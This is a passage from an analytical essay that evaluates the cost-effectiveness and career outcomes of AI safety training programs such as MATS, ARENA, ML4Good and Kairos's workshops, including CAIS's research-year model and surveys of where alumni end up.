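Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, is the usual example. Hobbhahn's claim that it would not exist without MATS appears again in *Marius Hobbhahn*, MATS's profile of him. He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that at MATS they could get to know other people and watch their research progress without committing to anything. His account is more persuasive than simple praise because it identifies what MATS did, and his cofounders could confirm or dispute it.

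Others may also deserve credit for the same success. A charitable fund gave Hobbhahn $30,103 in July 2022 for nine months of independent AI safety research alongside his doctorate. The fund's grant record, also titled *Marius Hobbhahn*, lists the founding of Apollo among the outcomes. The grant period overlapped with his time at MATS in the winter of 2022–23, and he had attended AI Safety Camp before that. The grant, MATS and the camp may each have been necessary, so there is the same risk of triple counting as with Nanda's career.

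When Kidd cited Hobbhahn's statement in reply to Thomas-Walters's audit, another commenter pointed to standards in global health and asked for at least a comparison with rejected applicants. That comparison would work well for ordinary placements but badly for founders, because a program may produce only one organization like Apollo in several years, and a comparison group of a hundred people might contain no such founders by chance. For rare successes, a careful account of how the founders met may be the best evidence available.

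Any credit for Apollo also depends on what would have taken its place. Hobbhahn was already doing AI safety research, so MATS did not bring him into the field, and Apollo's later employees may have had other safety jobs open to them. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, another alumni organization, thinks something like its research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that he and his colleagues probably brought it forward by more than a year. How much of that speedup is due to MATS is a separate question.

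### How many alumni work on capabilities

Some people worry that MATS also supplies staff for capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. The skills overlap, and AI companies pay well for them. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* called this a big concern about fieldbuilding in general and asked how often it happens.

Estimates of the share of alumni working on capabilities vary by data source. In the 2024 survey, the share was 1.4% of respondents, or one of 72. A MATS staff member said in the same discussion that the program's long-term career data showed about eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. If 80% of alumni work in safety, that ratio implies that about 10% work on capabilities. Later cohorts and job changes may explain part of the gap, and so may non-response among alumni who now work on capabilities.

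Clay's estimate falls between the two. He estimated that about 4.5% of the people in his dataset, or around 30, work at frontier labs but not explicitly on a safety team. Some of them may do policy or operations work, and he did not count people who work on capabilities at other companies.

People who accept the ratio of eight to one would still disagree about what it means. MATS's defenders argue that safety is much more neglected than capabilities, so each person added to it makes more difference. One of them gave the example of a program that adds 500 people to each group in a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, which would lower the ratio from ten to one to seven to one. The MATS staff member thought that one typical new safety researcher might offset about 100 capabilities researchers, but did not think ten was crazy. On either number, MATS does far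 more good than harm. The harm would equal the good only if one alumnus in capabilities did as much harm as eight in safety did good.

Another commenter questioned whether all the safety jobs should count as good outcomes in the ratio, because much of this research makes current models behave better, which also makes them easier to sell, and it may not work on systems far more intelligent than people. Anyone who believes this would count some alignment jobs as capabilities work, and a survey of job titles would not change their mind. Habryka proposed looking at incentives instead. He is wary of programs that mostly send people to places that reward building more powerful AI, and more favorable to those that put people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. By that test, a safety job at an AI company could count against MATS.

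Both sides are also arguing about placements, but a ratio of current jobs cannot show whether MATS more often moved people into safety or helped them get capabilities jobs. Some alumni in capabilities would have gone there without MATS, and 21% of the winter 2023–24 fellows expected to be at a technology company if the program did not exist. MATS may have moved some of these fellows from ordinary technology jobs into safety. It may also have given others the research experience and contacts they needed to get a capabilities job.

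### What a fellow costs

For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, a total of $27,000 before housing, meals, travel, offices and a research manager. The AI Safety Camp organizer's guess of around $50,000 per fellow would leave about $23,000 for the rest, which seems plausible for three months in Berkeley or London.

At $50,000 per fellow, the 2024 survey implies a cost of about $64,000 per placement if non-respondents were as likely as respondents to work on alignment. The bounds are about $56,000 and $139,000. The cost per counterfactual entrant would be higher. For example, if half of the placements would have happened anyway, the $64,000 estimate would become $128,000.

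Six months of the funded extension would add $38,400 per fellow in stipends alone, at the $6,400 a month that MATS is offering its early 2027 cohort. An evaluator who counts the papers and jobs that come out of the extension should include that money too. A commenter on *Where do AI safety fellows go* reported that, on average, about 10% of each MATS cohort had been in an earlier one, so the cost per person is somewhat higher than the cost per place.

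None of these figures include the mentors' unpaid time. When MATS surveyed its winter 2023–24 mentors, 95% said that taking on another fellow would have slowed their own projects. In return, fellows help with the mentors' research, and MATS's research managers take over some of the supervision. But Kidd says that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. If he is right, mentors' time may be the most valuable resource the program uses, and fellows who would have entered the field anyway take up as much of it as those who would not.

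## The Center for AI Safety's model of research years per dollar

A cost per researcher doesn't account for how soon each person enters the field or how long they stay. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and fieldbuilding, published models it had commissioned to measure the amount of research instead of the number of people. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies these models to four programs, one of them residential.

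### From a participant to a research year

The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of work (50 weeks of 40 hours) by a research scientist whose ability is average for the machine learning field. The scientist does the work now, at peak productivity, and stays in AI. The topic is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them.

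Other work counts for more or less than this, according to three exchange rates:

a. Scientist-equivalence compares types of job. A research scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1.

b. Ability compares people in the same type of job. The average machine learning researcher counts as 1.

c. Relevance compares topics. Adversarial robustness counts as 1, research on trojans (hidden behaviors that someone has planted in a model) as 10, and topics with little bearing on safety as 0.

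The formula for one participant is:

QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

The integral adds up a person's research over the 60 years after the program starts. In the model, productivity changes over a career, the chance of still working in AI falls, and research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay. The modelers calculate the total once with the program and once without it. They multiply the difference by the number of participants to get the program's benefit, then divide that by the cost in millions of dollars to get its cost-effectiveness.

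The post starts with a hypothetical program that spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and, if so, works from year 2 to year 60. The program leads them to study adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Before discounting and the other adjustments, each participant adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Ten participants add 11.6, which is 58 QARYs per $1 million.

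In this example, the program changes only what people work on, not how likely they are to become scientists. A program can also gain QARYs by making a research career more likely or making it start sooner. At a 20% discount rate, a career that starts a year later is worth 20% less, so helping five people start a year earlier is worth as much as adding one person who would never have entered. This is a useful way to value earlier starts, but the formula has no term for replacement.

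QARYs cover only technical research, so an alumnus who becomes a lobbyist or a government official adds none, and the formula would give no value to a bootcamp's governance track.

### The programs and their results

The four programs are:

a. the Atlas Fellowship, a 10-day in-person program for high-school students that taught rationality and some AI safety and provided a scholarship;

b. MLSS, a summer course in machine learning safety for undergraduates, which CAIS ran and has since discontinued;

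c. a well-funded AI safety group at a top university;

d. stipends for undergraduates doing safety research.

Atlas is the only immersive program. Its format closely resembles a short residential camp, but its participants were much younger than most bootcamp participants. For comparison, the post also models paying a very able scientist for one year, or a very able PhD student for five years, to work on trojans instead of something irrelevant to safety.

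| Program | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

Atlas comes last by a wide margin, at more than $200,000 per QARY.

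### The Atlas Fellowship, stage by stage

The post adds the inputs in four stages, so one can see how each of them affects the result for Atlas:

| Inputs added | QARYs | QARYs per participant | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 130 | 1.2 | 15 |
| Chance of a research career, type of job | 350 | 3 | 39 |
| Ability and relevance | 3,100 | 28 | 340 |
| Productivity, staying in AI, discounting | 43 | 0.4 | 4.7 |

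The first stage treats every participant like the undergraduates in the invented example. Dividing 130 QARYs by 1.16 gives about 110 participants, at roughly $80,000 each. The budget consists of $1.36 million in fixed costs, a category that includes buying property, and $7.64 million in costs that grow with the number of participants, such as scholarships.

The second stage replaces the flat 2% with a series of steps: a participant has to pursue safety research seriously, for example through an internship, then perhaps get into a top PhD program, and then win a post at a well-known research institution. The modelers estimate the chances with and without the program and weight each outcome by type of job. They expect someone who completes a PhD to count as about 0.67 of a scientist on average. A professor counts as 10 scientists, so a 5% chance of a professorship would contribute 0.5 of the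 0.67.

In the third stage the benefit rises almost ninefold. The modelers put the average ability of Atlas participants at 1.1, so nearly all of the increase comes from relevance, because they assume that participants who become researchers will work on much more useful topics than they otherwise would have. The model does allow for some students leaving these topics after a PhD.

The adjustments in the last stage divide the benefit by about 70. Atlas students were still at school, so most of their research would happen many years later. For the university group, which included PhD students, the same adjustments divide the benefit by only about 20.

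Atlas does poorly mainly because of its cost per participant. At the first stage, programs differ only in cost and number of participants, and the undergraduate stipends already do nearly 40 times as well as Atlas. With all the other inputs included, they do about 70 times as well, so the assumptions about careers, ability, topics and timing less than double the gap.

Atlas produces 0.4 QARYs per participant, compared with about 0.1 for MLSS and 0.3 for the university group, using participant numbers worked out in the same way. If a camp had the same effect on the same students for $8,000 each, it would produce about 48 QARYs per $1 million, more than MLSS or funding a PhD student. But a camp that cheap could not offer a large scholarship and might attract weaker applicants. The result is better evidence about spending $80,000 on a high-school student than about ten-day camps in general.

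### Where the inputs came from

Costs and participant numbers are the model's inputs closest to measurements. The modelers treated each program as if it had not yet happened, but they often based these figures on recent editions of the program.

The other inputs are mainly judgments. CAIS surveyed people who run such programs and combined their answers with its own staff's views. The post calls the assumptions "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone". According to the post, most came second-hand after brief thought, and the modelers then adjusted them for consistency and for disagreements between CAIS staff and outsiders. The post mentions no follow-up of participants' careers and no comparison group.

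The Atlas inputs are weaker still, because the key organizers were too busy to discuss them. To compensate, the modelers tended to make optimistic assumptions when they were deeply uncertain about an outside program. For example, they assigned a much higher scientist-equivalence to Atlas participants who skip a PhD than to similar participants in the other programs. Atlas's last place is therefore unlikely to be due to pessimistic assumptions.

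The Center for AI Safety's *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models* is a public spreadsheet with separate tabs for inputs, derived values and contentious terms. CAIS also published the code. This is much more open than most fieldbuilding evaluations and lets readers replace CAIS's guesses with their own, though it doesn't make CAIS's guesses more accurate.

### Halving the effect or shortening the career

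The invented program shows how much the guesses matter. Its result would still be 58 QARYs per $1 million if, instead of changing participants' topics, it raised their chance of a career in safety research from zero to 2%. The table changes one assumption at a time, with and without a 20% annual discount:

| Assumption | QARYs per $1 million, no discount | QARYs per $1 million, 20% discount |
|---|---|---|
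| 2% effect, research from year 2 to year 60 | 58 | 2.9 |
| 1% effect | 29 | 1.4 |
| Career lasts 10 years | 10 | 2.6 |
| Career lasts 5 years | 5 | 1.9 |
| Research starts in year 8 | 52 | 0.75 |

Halving the effect halves the result in both columns. Shortening the career matters much less once there is a discount, because a 10-year career then keeps nearly 90% of the value of a 58-year one. Delaying the career matters more, since starting in year 8 instead of year 2, as a student might after a PhD, removes about three quarters of the value.

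When a program changes both careers and research topics, halving its assumed effect on one or both does not halve the gain. Suppose a program raises the chance of a research career from 1% to 2% and the relevance of the research from 5 to 10. The gain is 0.02 × 10 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.15 QARYs per year of research time. If the chance rises only to 1.5%, the gain falls by a third, to 0.10. If relevance also rises only to 7.5, the gain is about 0.06, or 42% of the original.

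The modelers varied the inputs they considered less contentious and found the results surprisingly stable. For instance, they multiplied or divided fixed costs other than labor by about three. However, they changed graduating students' chances of getting a research post by only about a third, and they seem to have applied the same change with and without the program. The tests therefore don't show how much the results depend on the program's effect on careers, which is the input with the least evidence behind it.

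The Center for AI Safety treated relevance as contentious and found that switching between two plausible views about which research matters could change a program's estimated impact by a factor of 1,000. A 10% chance of moving someone to a topic with a relevance of 100 is worth the same as a 1% chance of moving them to one with a relevance of 1,000, and there is no agreed way to decide a topic's relevance.

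The discount rate is also a matter of opinion. CAIS argues that new research areas tend to grow exponentially, so people who arrive early have more influence on them. It thinks that if interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of AI models, had begun a year earlier, the area might have had 20% more researchers in 2023. At a 20% discount rate, one research year today is worth about six research years eight years from now. CAIS considers even a 30% rate plausible, and short timelines would raise the rate. Others think that the best safety work has to wait for more advanced models. If research becomes 20% more valuable each year, a research year today is worth less than a quarter of one eight years from now.

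This disagreement matters a lot for whether to fund students at all, but less for which student program to fund, since most programs produce researchers at about the same time. The university group is the exception, ranking first at very high discount rates and tied for last at very low ones.

### Converting $30,000 per researcher

A cost per researcher converts into the model's terms with one more assumption, the number of QARYs each researcher produces:

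QARYs per $1 million = 1,000,000 × QARYs per researcher / cost per researcher

The cost has to be per counterfactual entrant, because the model subtracts what would have happened anyway.

When a reader mentioned the model in the discussion of AI Safety Camp, Holton tried the conversion with $30,000, the top of the camp's published range. He assumed 10 QARYs per researcher and got about 333 QARYs per $1 million. He thought this was similar to the model's estimate for MLSS and took it as a sign that the two approaches gave comparable results, but the final estimate for MLSS is 19. The undergraduate stipends have a similar figure, at 340.

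Another commenter pointed out that 10 QARYs per researcher was too many. At a 20% discount rate, even an endless career is worth about five years of present research. Many alumni would also be engineers, who each count as a tenth of a scientist. Holton then cut his estimate to about 75 and noted that a three-year delay before alumni entered the field would halve it again.

His revised calculation still assumes that alumni work on topics exactly as relevant as adversarial robustness. The last row changes that assumption:

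| Assumption added | QARYs per researcher | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 QARYs per researcher | 10 | 333 |
| Ten years of work, discounted at 20% | 4.5 | 150 |
| Half are scientists, and engineers count as zero | 2.25 | 75 |
| Research starts three years later | 1.15 | 38 |
| Topics are 10 times as relevant | 11.5 | 380 |

So the camp could be about as cost-effective as funding a PhD student or slightly more cost-effective than the stipends, depending on a relevance score that nobody has measured.

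The match between 333 and 340 is weak evidence for either estimate. Holton chose 10 QARYs as a round number, and the match disappeared when he applied the model's discount rate. The published results are also so spread out that most conversions would be fairly close to one of them. Even 38, the lowest figure in the table, is close to the 35 for funding a PhD student.

The two estimates do little to confirm each other because both depend on guesses about what participants would have done otherwise. Arb Research had only 70% confidence in the success rate behind the camp's figure. Its survey had found four people who entered the field because of the camp, or 1.6% of the 249 participants if no non-respondent did the same. At that rate, a $300,000 program with 100 participants would cost almost $190,000 per counterfactual entrant, and Holton's figure of 333 would fall to 53. The CAIS figures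 come from practitioners and staff, who also had no comparison group when they estimated the programs' effects. If people in the field generally overestimate how much such programs change careers, both estimates are too high even though they agree.

### Readers' questions and later use

One reader asked how the modelers had set the adjustments for job type and ability, and whether Atlas gained so much from the relevance adjustment because its participants were otherwise unlikely to do useful AI work. The reader also asked which inputs came from program data and which from CAIS's own views. The comment appears to have received no reply. The questions are fair because the adjustments for ability and relevance together multiplied the benefit of Atlas by nine.

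According to the post, researchers may differ in ability by several orders of magnitude, but nobody can confidently predict this while they are still students. This explains why the average ability scores for undergraduates and high-school students are so close to 1, but not why Atlas gets 1.1 and MLSS 0.9. If Atlas could reliably pick people who would become ten times as productive as the average researcher, its result would rise to about 43 QARYs per $1 million.

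The comparison with direct funding does assume such people. A second reader couldn't see how one scientist could produce 84 QARYs in a year. According to the replies, the scientist has 10 times the average ability and works on a topic with 10 times the relevance, which gives 100 before discounting and a small adjustment for productivity. For the PhD student, lower scientist-equivalence and productivity outweigh the longer period of funding. According to one reply, counting a PhD student as a tenth of a scientist is reasonable because few students become scientists and scientists probably have more than ten times as many citations. A third reader found that every ability setting in the code was equal to one and asked where the 10 came from, but that question also appears to have gone unanswered.

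The most surprising result is in a companion analysis of programs for people already working in machine learning, which estimates that a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a large research conference, produced 150 QARYs, or 29,000 per $1 million. Those 150 QARYs are more than three times the total benefit of the $9 million Atlas budget. A reader who examined the code found that it assumed the event made attendees' research about 25% more relevant. The reader calculated a benefit of about half a QARY per attendee, slightly more than the estimate for ten days with an Atlas student. Discounting explains some of the difference, since the attendees were already doing research. Still, it is hard to believe that one social event changed so much research, and the reader asked what the assumption was based on. The code also seemed to divide a total by 400 attendees while assuming an average of about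 312.

CAIS said in 2023 that the models had helped it evaluate fieldbuilding programs, and that they should support decisions rather than determine them. By then it had replaced MLSS with another course that it expected to be more cost-effective, but it did not say it made the change because of the model. CAIS does not appear to have published revised results since, and no outside funder appears to have said publicly that it used the model to decide on a grant.

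## Technical bootcamps: ML4Good, ARENA and MLAB

CAIS mostly had to guess how much a program changes its participants. Technical bootcamps could measure some of this, since they can repeat the same short course and survey a whole cohort on its first and last days. ARENA surveys participants before and after its course. ML4Good has surveyed its alumni and calculated a cost per outcome. Redwood Research, which ran MLAB, seems to have published no evaluation of it.

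### What they teach and whom they admit

ML4Good is a short residential program, so its results apply most directly to similar programs. It began in France in 2022 as a project of the organization EffiSciences. Carolina Oliveira, who worked for ML4Good at the time, said in an interview that its founder had also tried hackathons, online courses and talks, and had found bootcamps the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to AI safety full-time. She gave no figures for the comparison.

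An early version of the ML4Good bootcamp lasted ten days. Participants spent seven of them on deep learning, for example building an image-recognition network from scratch, and three on safety research and career planning. The current version lasts eight days and covers more governance and general AI safety. Some of its technical exercises come from ARENA.

About 130 to 150 people apply for each ML4Good bootcamp. ML4Good interviews around 40 and admits about 20. The interview lasts 15 minutes and mainly covers motivation and plans, which count for more than technical background. ML4Good added the interview because applicants can use language models to fake enthusiasm in writing. For summer 2026, ML4Good wanted people who had already taken a first step, such as an introductory course or extensive reading, and who hoped to reach a fellowship, job or project sooner.

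ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is longer and more technical. Its eighth round ran for five weeks in London in May and June 2026 and received 571 applications. ARENA selected participants through a coding test and interviews, and 27 people started and 26 finished. They worked full-time at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that many people in the field use, and ARENA housed them 40 minutes away.

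The first week, on neural networks, is optional. Participants then spend a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) and evaluations, which test what AI models can do. In the last week they do a project and plan their careers. ARENA selects for programming ability and for how likely applicants are to work on safety rather than AI in general. Twelve of the 26 held or were pursuing doctorates, and eight came from AI safety work or fellowships.

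MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, ran in Berkeley in 2022 for about three weeks at a time. Like ARENA, it took people who could already program and had them build and study machine learning models.

### ML4Good's impact assessment

In 2026, criticism of the field's evaluations prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. Its announcement described the methods but did not repeat the results. ML4Good said it had chosen its outcome measures before surveying alumni, published the response rate, tried to extrapolate to people who did not answer, and calculated a fully loaded cost per outcome. It also published caveats with its headline figure. Few programs in the field do more than one of these things.

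ML4Good acknowledged that it had no comparison group, which it hoped to add for its next cohort, and that it had not chosen its outcome measures before the bootcamps took place. Choosing measures before the survey prevents an evaluator from picking the most flattering one after seeing the answers, but staff who already know what some alumni are doing can still choose a definition of success that fits them. For instance, if several alumni have started fellowships, staff may be tempted to count a fellowship as a success.

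The cost per outcome depends heavily on which costs ML4Good includes. Oliveira put the average budget at about €30,000 per bootcamp, or €1,500 per participant. One bootcamp for 20 people cost €22,000, and another for 26 people cost about €40,000. The largest expense was pay for teachers, teaching assistants and sometimes a cook, followed by the venue.

She did not say whether these budgets included ML4Good's two full-time staff, who were running 12 bootcamps that year. If the budgets excluded them and they cost €120,000 a year together (an invented figure), each bootcamp would cost €10,000 more. The average would then be €40,000, or €2,000 per participant. Each counterfactual entrant would cost €40,000 if there were one per bootcamp, or €80,000 if there were one for every two bootcamps.

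Extrapolating to non-respondents can change such figures as much as the accounting does. Suppose that ten bootcamps cost €400,000 and have 200 alumni, of whom 100 answer a survey. Thirty of the 100 work in AI safety, and 12 of those 30 say they would not have done so without the bootcamp. The evaluator then has to assume something about the other 100:

| Assumption about non-respondents | Placements | Counterfactual entrants | Cost per counterfactual entrant |
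|---|---|---|---|
| Same as respondents | 60 | 24 | €17,000 |
| Half as likely to be placed, and half as likely to owe it to the bootcamp | 45 | 15 | €27,000 |
| None works in AI safety | 30 | 12 | €33,000 |

The first row gives the simplest extrapolation, which assumes that whether alumni answered the survey is unrelated to how their careers went or how much the bootcamp helped. This is optimistic because people who leave the field tend not to answer, and alumni who found safety jobs by another route and don't credit the bootcamp may not answer either. An evaluator therefore needs to adjust both the placement rate and the share of placements that alumni credit to the program.

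ML4Good asks applicants to commit to answering later surveys, though they sign nothing. This should raise the response rate and make the estimate less dependent on the assumption about non-respondents. Comparing early and late respondents, as CFAR did, would help to choose a realistic row. Neither step corrects the estimate if respondents are wrong about what they would have done without the bootcamp. If only six of the 12 owed their careers to it, the first row would apply the same error to non-respondents and count 24 entrants instead of 12.

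### ARENA's before-and-after surveys

ARENA has almost no problem with non-response. All 26 people who finished the eighth round answered a survey before it began and another on the last day. They rated their own skills out of ten and estimated how long they would have needed to learn the same material alone:

| Subject, each taught for one week | Before | After | Estimated weeks to learn alone |
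|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Gains on specific tasks were often larger. Confidence in building one kind of reinforcement learning agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9. Five weeks of full-time teaching should produce gains like these, and participants very likely learned a fair amount.

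The size of the gains is less certain, because self-ratings also depend on how much people think there is to know. Participants in the eighth round rated themselves lower at the start than those in the seventh, although more people had competed for places. ARENA suggested that its many doctoral students from other fields were especially conscious of what they lacked. If modesty lowered the first score, the increase overstates what they learned. When ARENA asked about this on the last day, most participants thought their first ratings had been broadly accurate, but a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, and two said they had overestimated themselves. ARENA already uses a coding test for admission, and a similar test at the end would measure the gains more directly.

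Learning the material alone would take an estimated 9.6 weeks in total, so a five-week program saves each participant a little over a month. Across 26 people, it saves about 2.3 years of study. This is a real gain, but small compared with adding even one long career to the field.

But some participants might never have done the studying without the program. One said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, more than learning it faster. Another doubted that they would have learned even 10% of the material alone. For people like these, the program saved much more than a month.

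ARENA's career results come from the same survey on the last day:

| Status | Participants |
|---|---|
| Confirmed full-time job in AI safety, starting within four months | 6 |
| In at least one hiring process for such a job | 6 |
| Applying | 8 |
| Planning to apply | 5 |
| Not planning to apply | 1 |

All six people with confirmed jobs had received their offers before ARENA began, so ARENA did not get them those offers. Two of the six people in hiring processes said they had got into them through being at ARENA or LISA. ARENA counts these two as "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither had a job yet. Even if both are hired, they might have found other safety jobs a few months later without ARENA.

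The last day of the bootcamp is too early to count jobs, and ARENA expects a fuller picture in the months that follow. It could already count jobs for the 27 participants in its sixth round, who have had a year to find work since the round ended in October 2025.

In its report on the eighth round, ARENA thanks Coefficient Giving for funding the program but gives no budget, so one can't calculate a cost per participant from it. Five weeks of housing, teaching and office space in London almost certainly cost far more than ML4Good's €1,500 to €2,000.

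### Persuasion and proof of ability

A bootcamp may also persuade participants to change careers, or signal their ability to employers. ARENA's surveys provide some evidence on persuasion. Participants in the eighth round rated their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them at 7.4 out of ten before the program and 8.7 at the end. Eighteen of the 26 said their career goals had shifted at least partly, but only four called the change significant.

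The average started high because participants had already chosen to spend five weeks on AI safety, and some had jobs in it waiting for them. A rise in confidence from 7 to 9 may not change what such a person does next, but a rise from 4 to 7 might determine an undecided participant's career. ARENA could show which happened by reporting the change separately for participants who began with low confidence. ARENA also says that losing confidence can be a useful result, since people who find that the work does not suit them can do something else.

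Enjoyment is a poor substitute for measuring gains in confidence. Participants in the seventh round of ARENA rated their enjoyment at 9.7, compared with 8.8 in the eighth, but their confidence in the field rose by only 0.4 points.

ML4Good is similarly limited in how much it can persuade participants, because it admits people mainly for their motivation, and applicants who need no persuading will do best in the interview. Oliveira said that one of ML4Good's main difficulties is reaching motivated people outside the existing AI safety community. If it solved this, its placement rate might fall while the number of people who entered the field because of the program rose.

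Proof of ability is the hardest of the three effects to see in these data. ARENA admitted about one applicant in 20 to its eighth round, so an employer who sees it on a resume can infer that the candidate passed a demanding selection process. That would be true even if the teaching were useless. ML4Good is probably weaker evidence of technical skill, because it selects for other things.

When participants described the most valuable thing they had gained from ARENA, 18 mentioned skills and knowledge, 12 mentioned connections, and four mentioned career prospects or direction. This suggests that ARENA does more teaching than certifying, but participants can't tell why an employer chose them. The two hiring processes could have resulted from new skills, ARENA's reputation, or meeting the right person at LISA. Researchers could survey employers to distinguish between these explanations and ask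 whether they would otherwise have hired someone as good.

### MLAB's missing count

Redwood was well placed to learn whether MLAB worked as a test of ability, because it could hire the people it had taught. But it does not appear to have published a retrospective on participants' careers or said how many it hired. Bergal's 2023 survey counted MLAB together with REMIX, so it gives no separate figure for MLAB.

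Even a simple count of participants whom Redwood later hired could mislead, because it would omit people such as Max Nadeau, who got his internship there through teaching at the bootcamp. Each bootcamp needs several junior teachers and gives them a trial period in the field, a benefit that evaluators rarely consider.

MLAB's participants finished about four years ago. Redwood has their names, and checking their public career profiles now would give a much more informative placement count than anything ARENA can collect on the last day of a course.

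### Whether the best three carry the program

An ML4Good organizer who has rated hundreds of applicants to AI safety programs argues against treating participants alike, as all of these counts do. The organizer's rough estimate is that the best three participants in a cohort of 15 will often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and the organizer says the program runs mostly for those three. It admits the others because nobody knows for certain who the best three will be, and because a larger group costs less per person.

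Following up applicants who narrowly missed admission would not measure the program's effect on those three either, because those applicants resemble the weakest participants rather than the strongest.

The organizer could not recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted who turned out to be in the best tenth. This is weak evidence that staff can rate people accurately, because even if the ratings were worthless, the lowest-rated of 15 participants would be the best in only one bootcamp out of 15. A senior researcher who looked back at 60 junior AI safety researchers had initially rated the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and "below average". Early ratings can evidently be wrong about the strongest people, which is a good reason to admit more than three.

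The evaluator whose criticism prompted ML4Good to publish accepts that impact may be very uneven, but argues that the program may make the largest difference to people it barely admitted, because the most impressive participants are the most likely to have found an AI safety job anyway.

The disagreement depends on how much more the best participants achieve and how much less the bootcamp changes their chances of entering the field. Suppose the best three would together produce as much valuable work as the other 12. If the bootcamp raises everyone's chance of entering by ten percentage points, each group accounts for half of its benefit. If it raises the chances of the best three by only two points, because nearly all of them would enter anyway, they account for a sixth of the benefit.

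This calculation leaves out acceleration, the main benefit the organizer hopes to provide for the best participants. In the same example, each of the three best participants is worth four of the others, so bringing one of them into the field six months early adds as much as two years of work by an ordinary participant, even if she would have entered anyway. The reply therefore weakens the claim that a bootcamp should get credit for its best participants' whole careers, but it doesn't show that running one for their sake is a mistake.

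The published data can't settle this question, because neither ML4Good nor ARENA reports results separately for its strongest participants. ML4Good could start by having staff record, on the last day of each bootcamp, which three people they expect to achieve the most. At 12 bootcamps a year, it would have 36 predictions to check after one year. Checking them would show how well staff can spot the best people and how unequal participants' careers are, but not how much the bootcamp contributed to those careers.

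## Three-day workshops: the Global Challenges Project and Kairos

The Global Challenges Project's workshops are residential, full-time and last three days. They also take students who are still deciding, whereas ML4Good selects mainly for motivation. Results from the workshops would apply directly to other short residential programs. But the main career evidence from Kairos, which now runs the workshops, combines all its programs, the largest of which is remote.

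### What students do and who gets in

Participants read introductory material before they arrive. According to *Director of Global Challenges Project*, a Kairos job advertisement from late 2025, a workshop starts with general ideas such as scope sensitivity, which means caring more about a problem when it affects more people. AI safety and biosecurity then get a day each, with an introductory talk by the director, presentations by guest speakers and social activities. A Williams College student who attended in January recalls in *Apply for Global Challenges Project’s fall workshop in Boston by Sep 8* that four experts presented their research and then stayed for hours to talk.

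The student had gone with three others and already knew about effective altruism from campus. That was probably typical, because Global Challenges Project (2024) asked for students who had shown interest in learning more about AI safety and biosecurity. It invited people who were unsure how much priority these problems deserved, people who had read introductions but did not know what to do next, and people already planning careers in the two fields. A workshop can change the direction of someone in the first group, but it can mainly help someone in the last group start sooner, since they would probably enter the field anyway.

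The project said it chose the applicants who would benefit most at their current stage. If staff can judge this well, the selection effect should be smaller than at a program that takes the most impressive applicants.

The project changed hands around the start of 2026, after its leaders took other jobs. Kairos advertised for a new director, with applications due December 14, 2025, and Topaz expected the workshops to resume in March or April. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* lists a workshop in Oxford for June 19–22. Kairos expected to run six in-person workshops of about 30 people each between June and November.

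### Cost and results before the transfer

The project does not appear to have published any results before the transfer, such as an alumni count, a follow-up survey or a cost per participant. The public information comes from Kairos and funders.

When Kairos took over, Topaz wrote that a workshop costs about as much per participant as SPAR, Kairos's part-time remote program of three-month mentored research projects. She also wrote that she believed the workshops' impact on participants was "within an order of magnitude" of SPAR's, but she gave neither the cost nor the data behind the comparison. Taken literally, and with equal costs, this means the workshops could be anywhere from a tenth to ten times as cost-effective as SPAR, a range too wide to be much help to a funder choosing between them.

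Grants give a very rough idea of the workshops' cost. Open Philanthropy's *Global Challenges Project General Support November 2024* (2024) records $496,000 for student workshops but no grant period. If that money paid for exactly the six workshops planned for 2025, with 20 to 35 people at each, the cost was roughly $2,400 to $4,100 per participant. Money left over from the previous grant or funding from another donor would change this estimate. Another Open Philanthropy grant to the project, for $687,589, is even less useful for estimating workshop costs because it was for several kinds of effective altruism community building, including a summer program for group leaders and a mentorship program.

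At $3,000 per participant, a workshop for 30 people costs $90,000. That is $90,000 per counterfactual entrant if the workshop adds one person to AI safety, or $30,000 if it adds three. Students who go into biosecurity are also successes for the project, but they aren't included in either figure.

Based on data it has not published, Kairos credits the workshops with a strong record of motivating talented students to work on the two problems. Motivation is reasonable to measure at the end of a weekend, but it can fade before a student graduates. The other public evidence is that seven people named the project in Bergal's 2023 survey. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal claims "massive amounts of evidence" that SPAR, university groups and workshops for young people are effective. She refers readers to her career stories for some of it, but none of the nine people in them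 mentions the Global Challenges Project.

### How Kairos found about 80 people

In 2026 Kairos looked for past participants who now work in AI safety. Kairos (2026) calls this a "shallow retrospective" and describes the steps in a footnote:

a. Staff gathered the records of everyone who had taken part in Kairos's programs.

b. An AI agent searched for these people and picked out those who seemed to have full-time jobs in AI safety.

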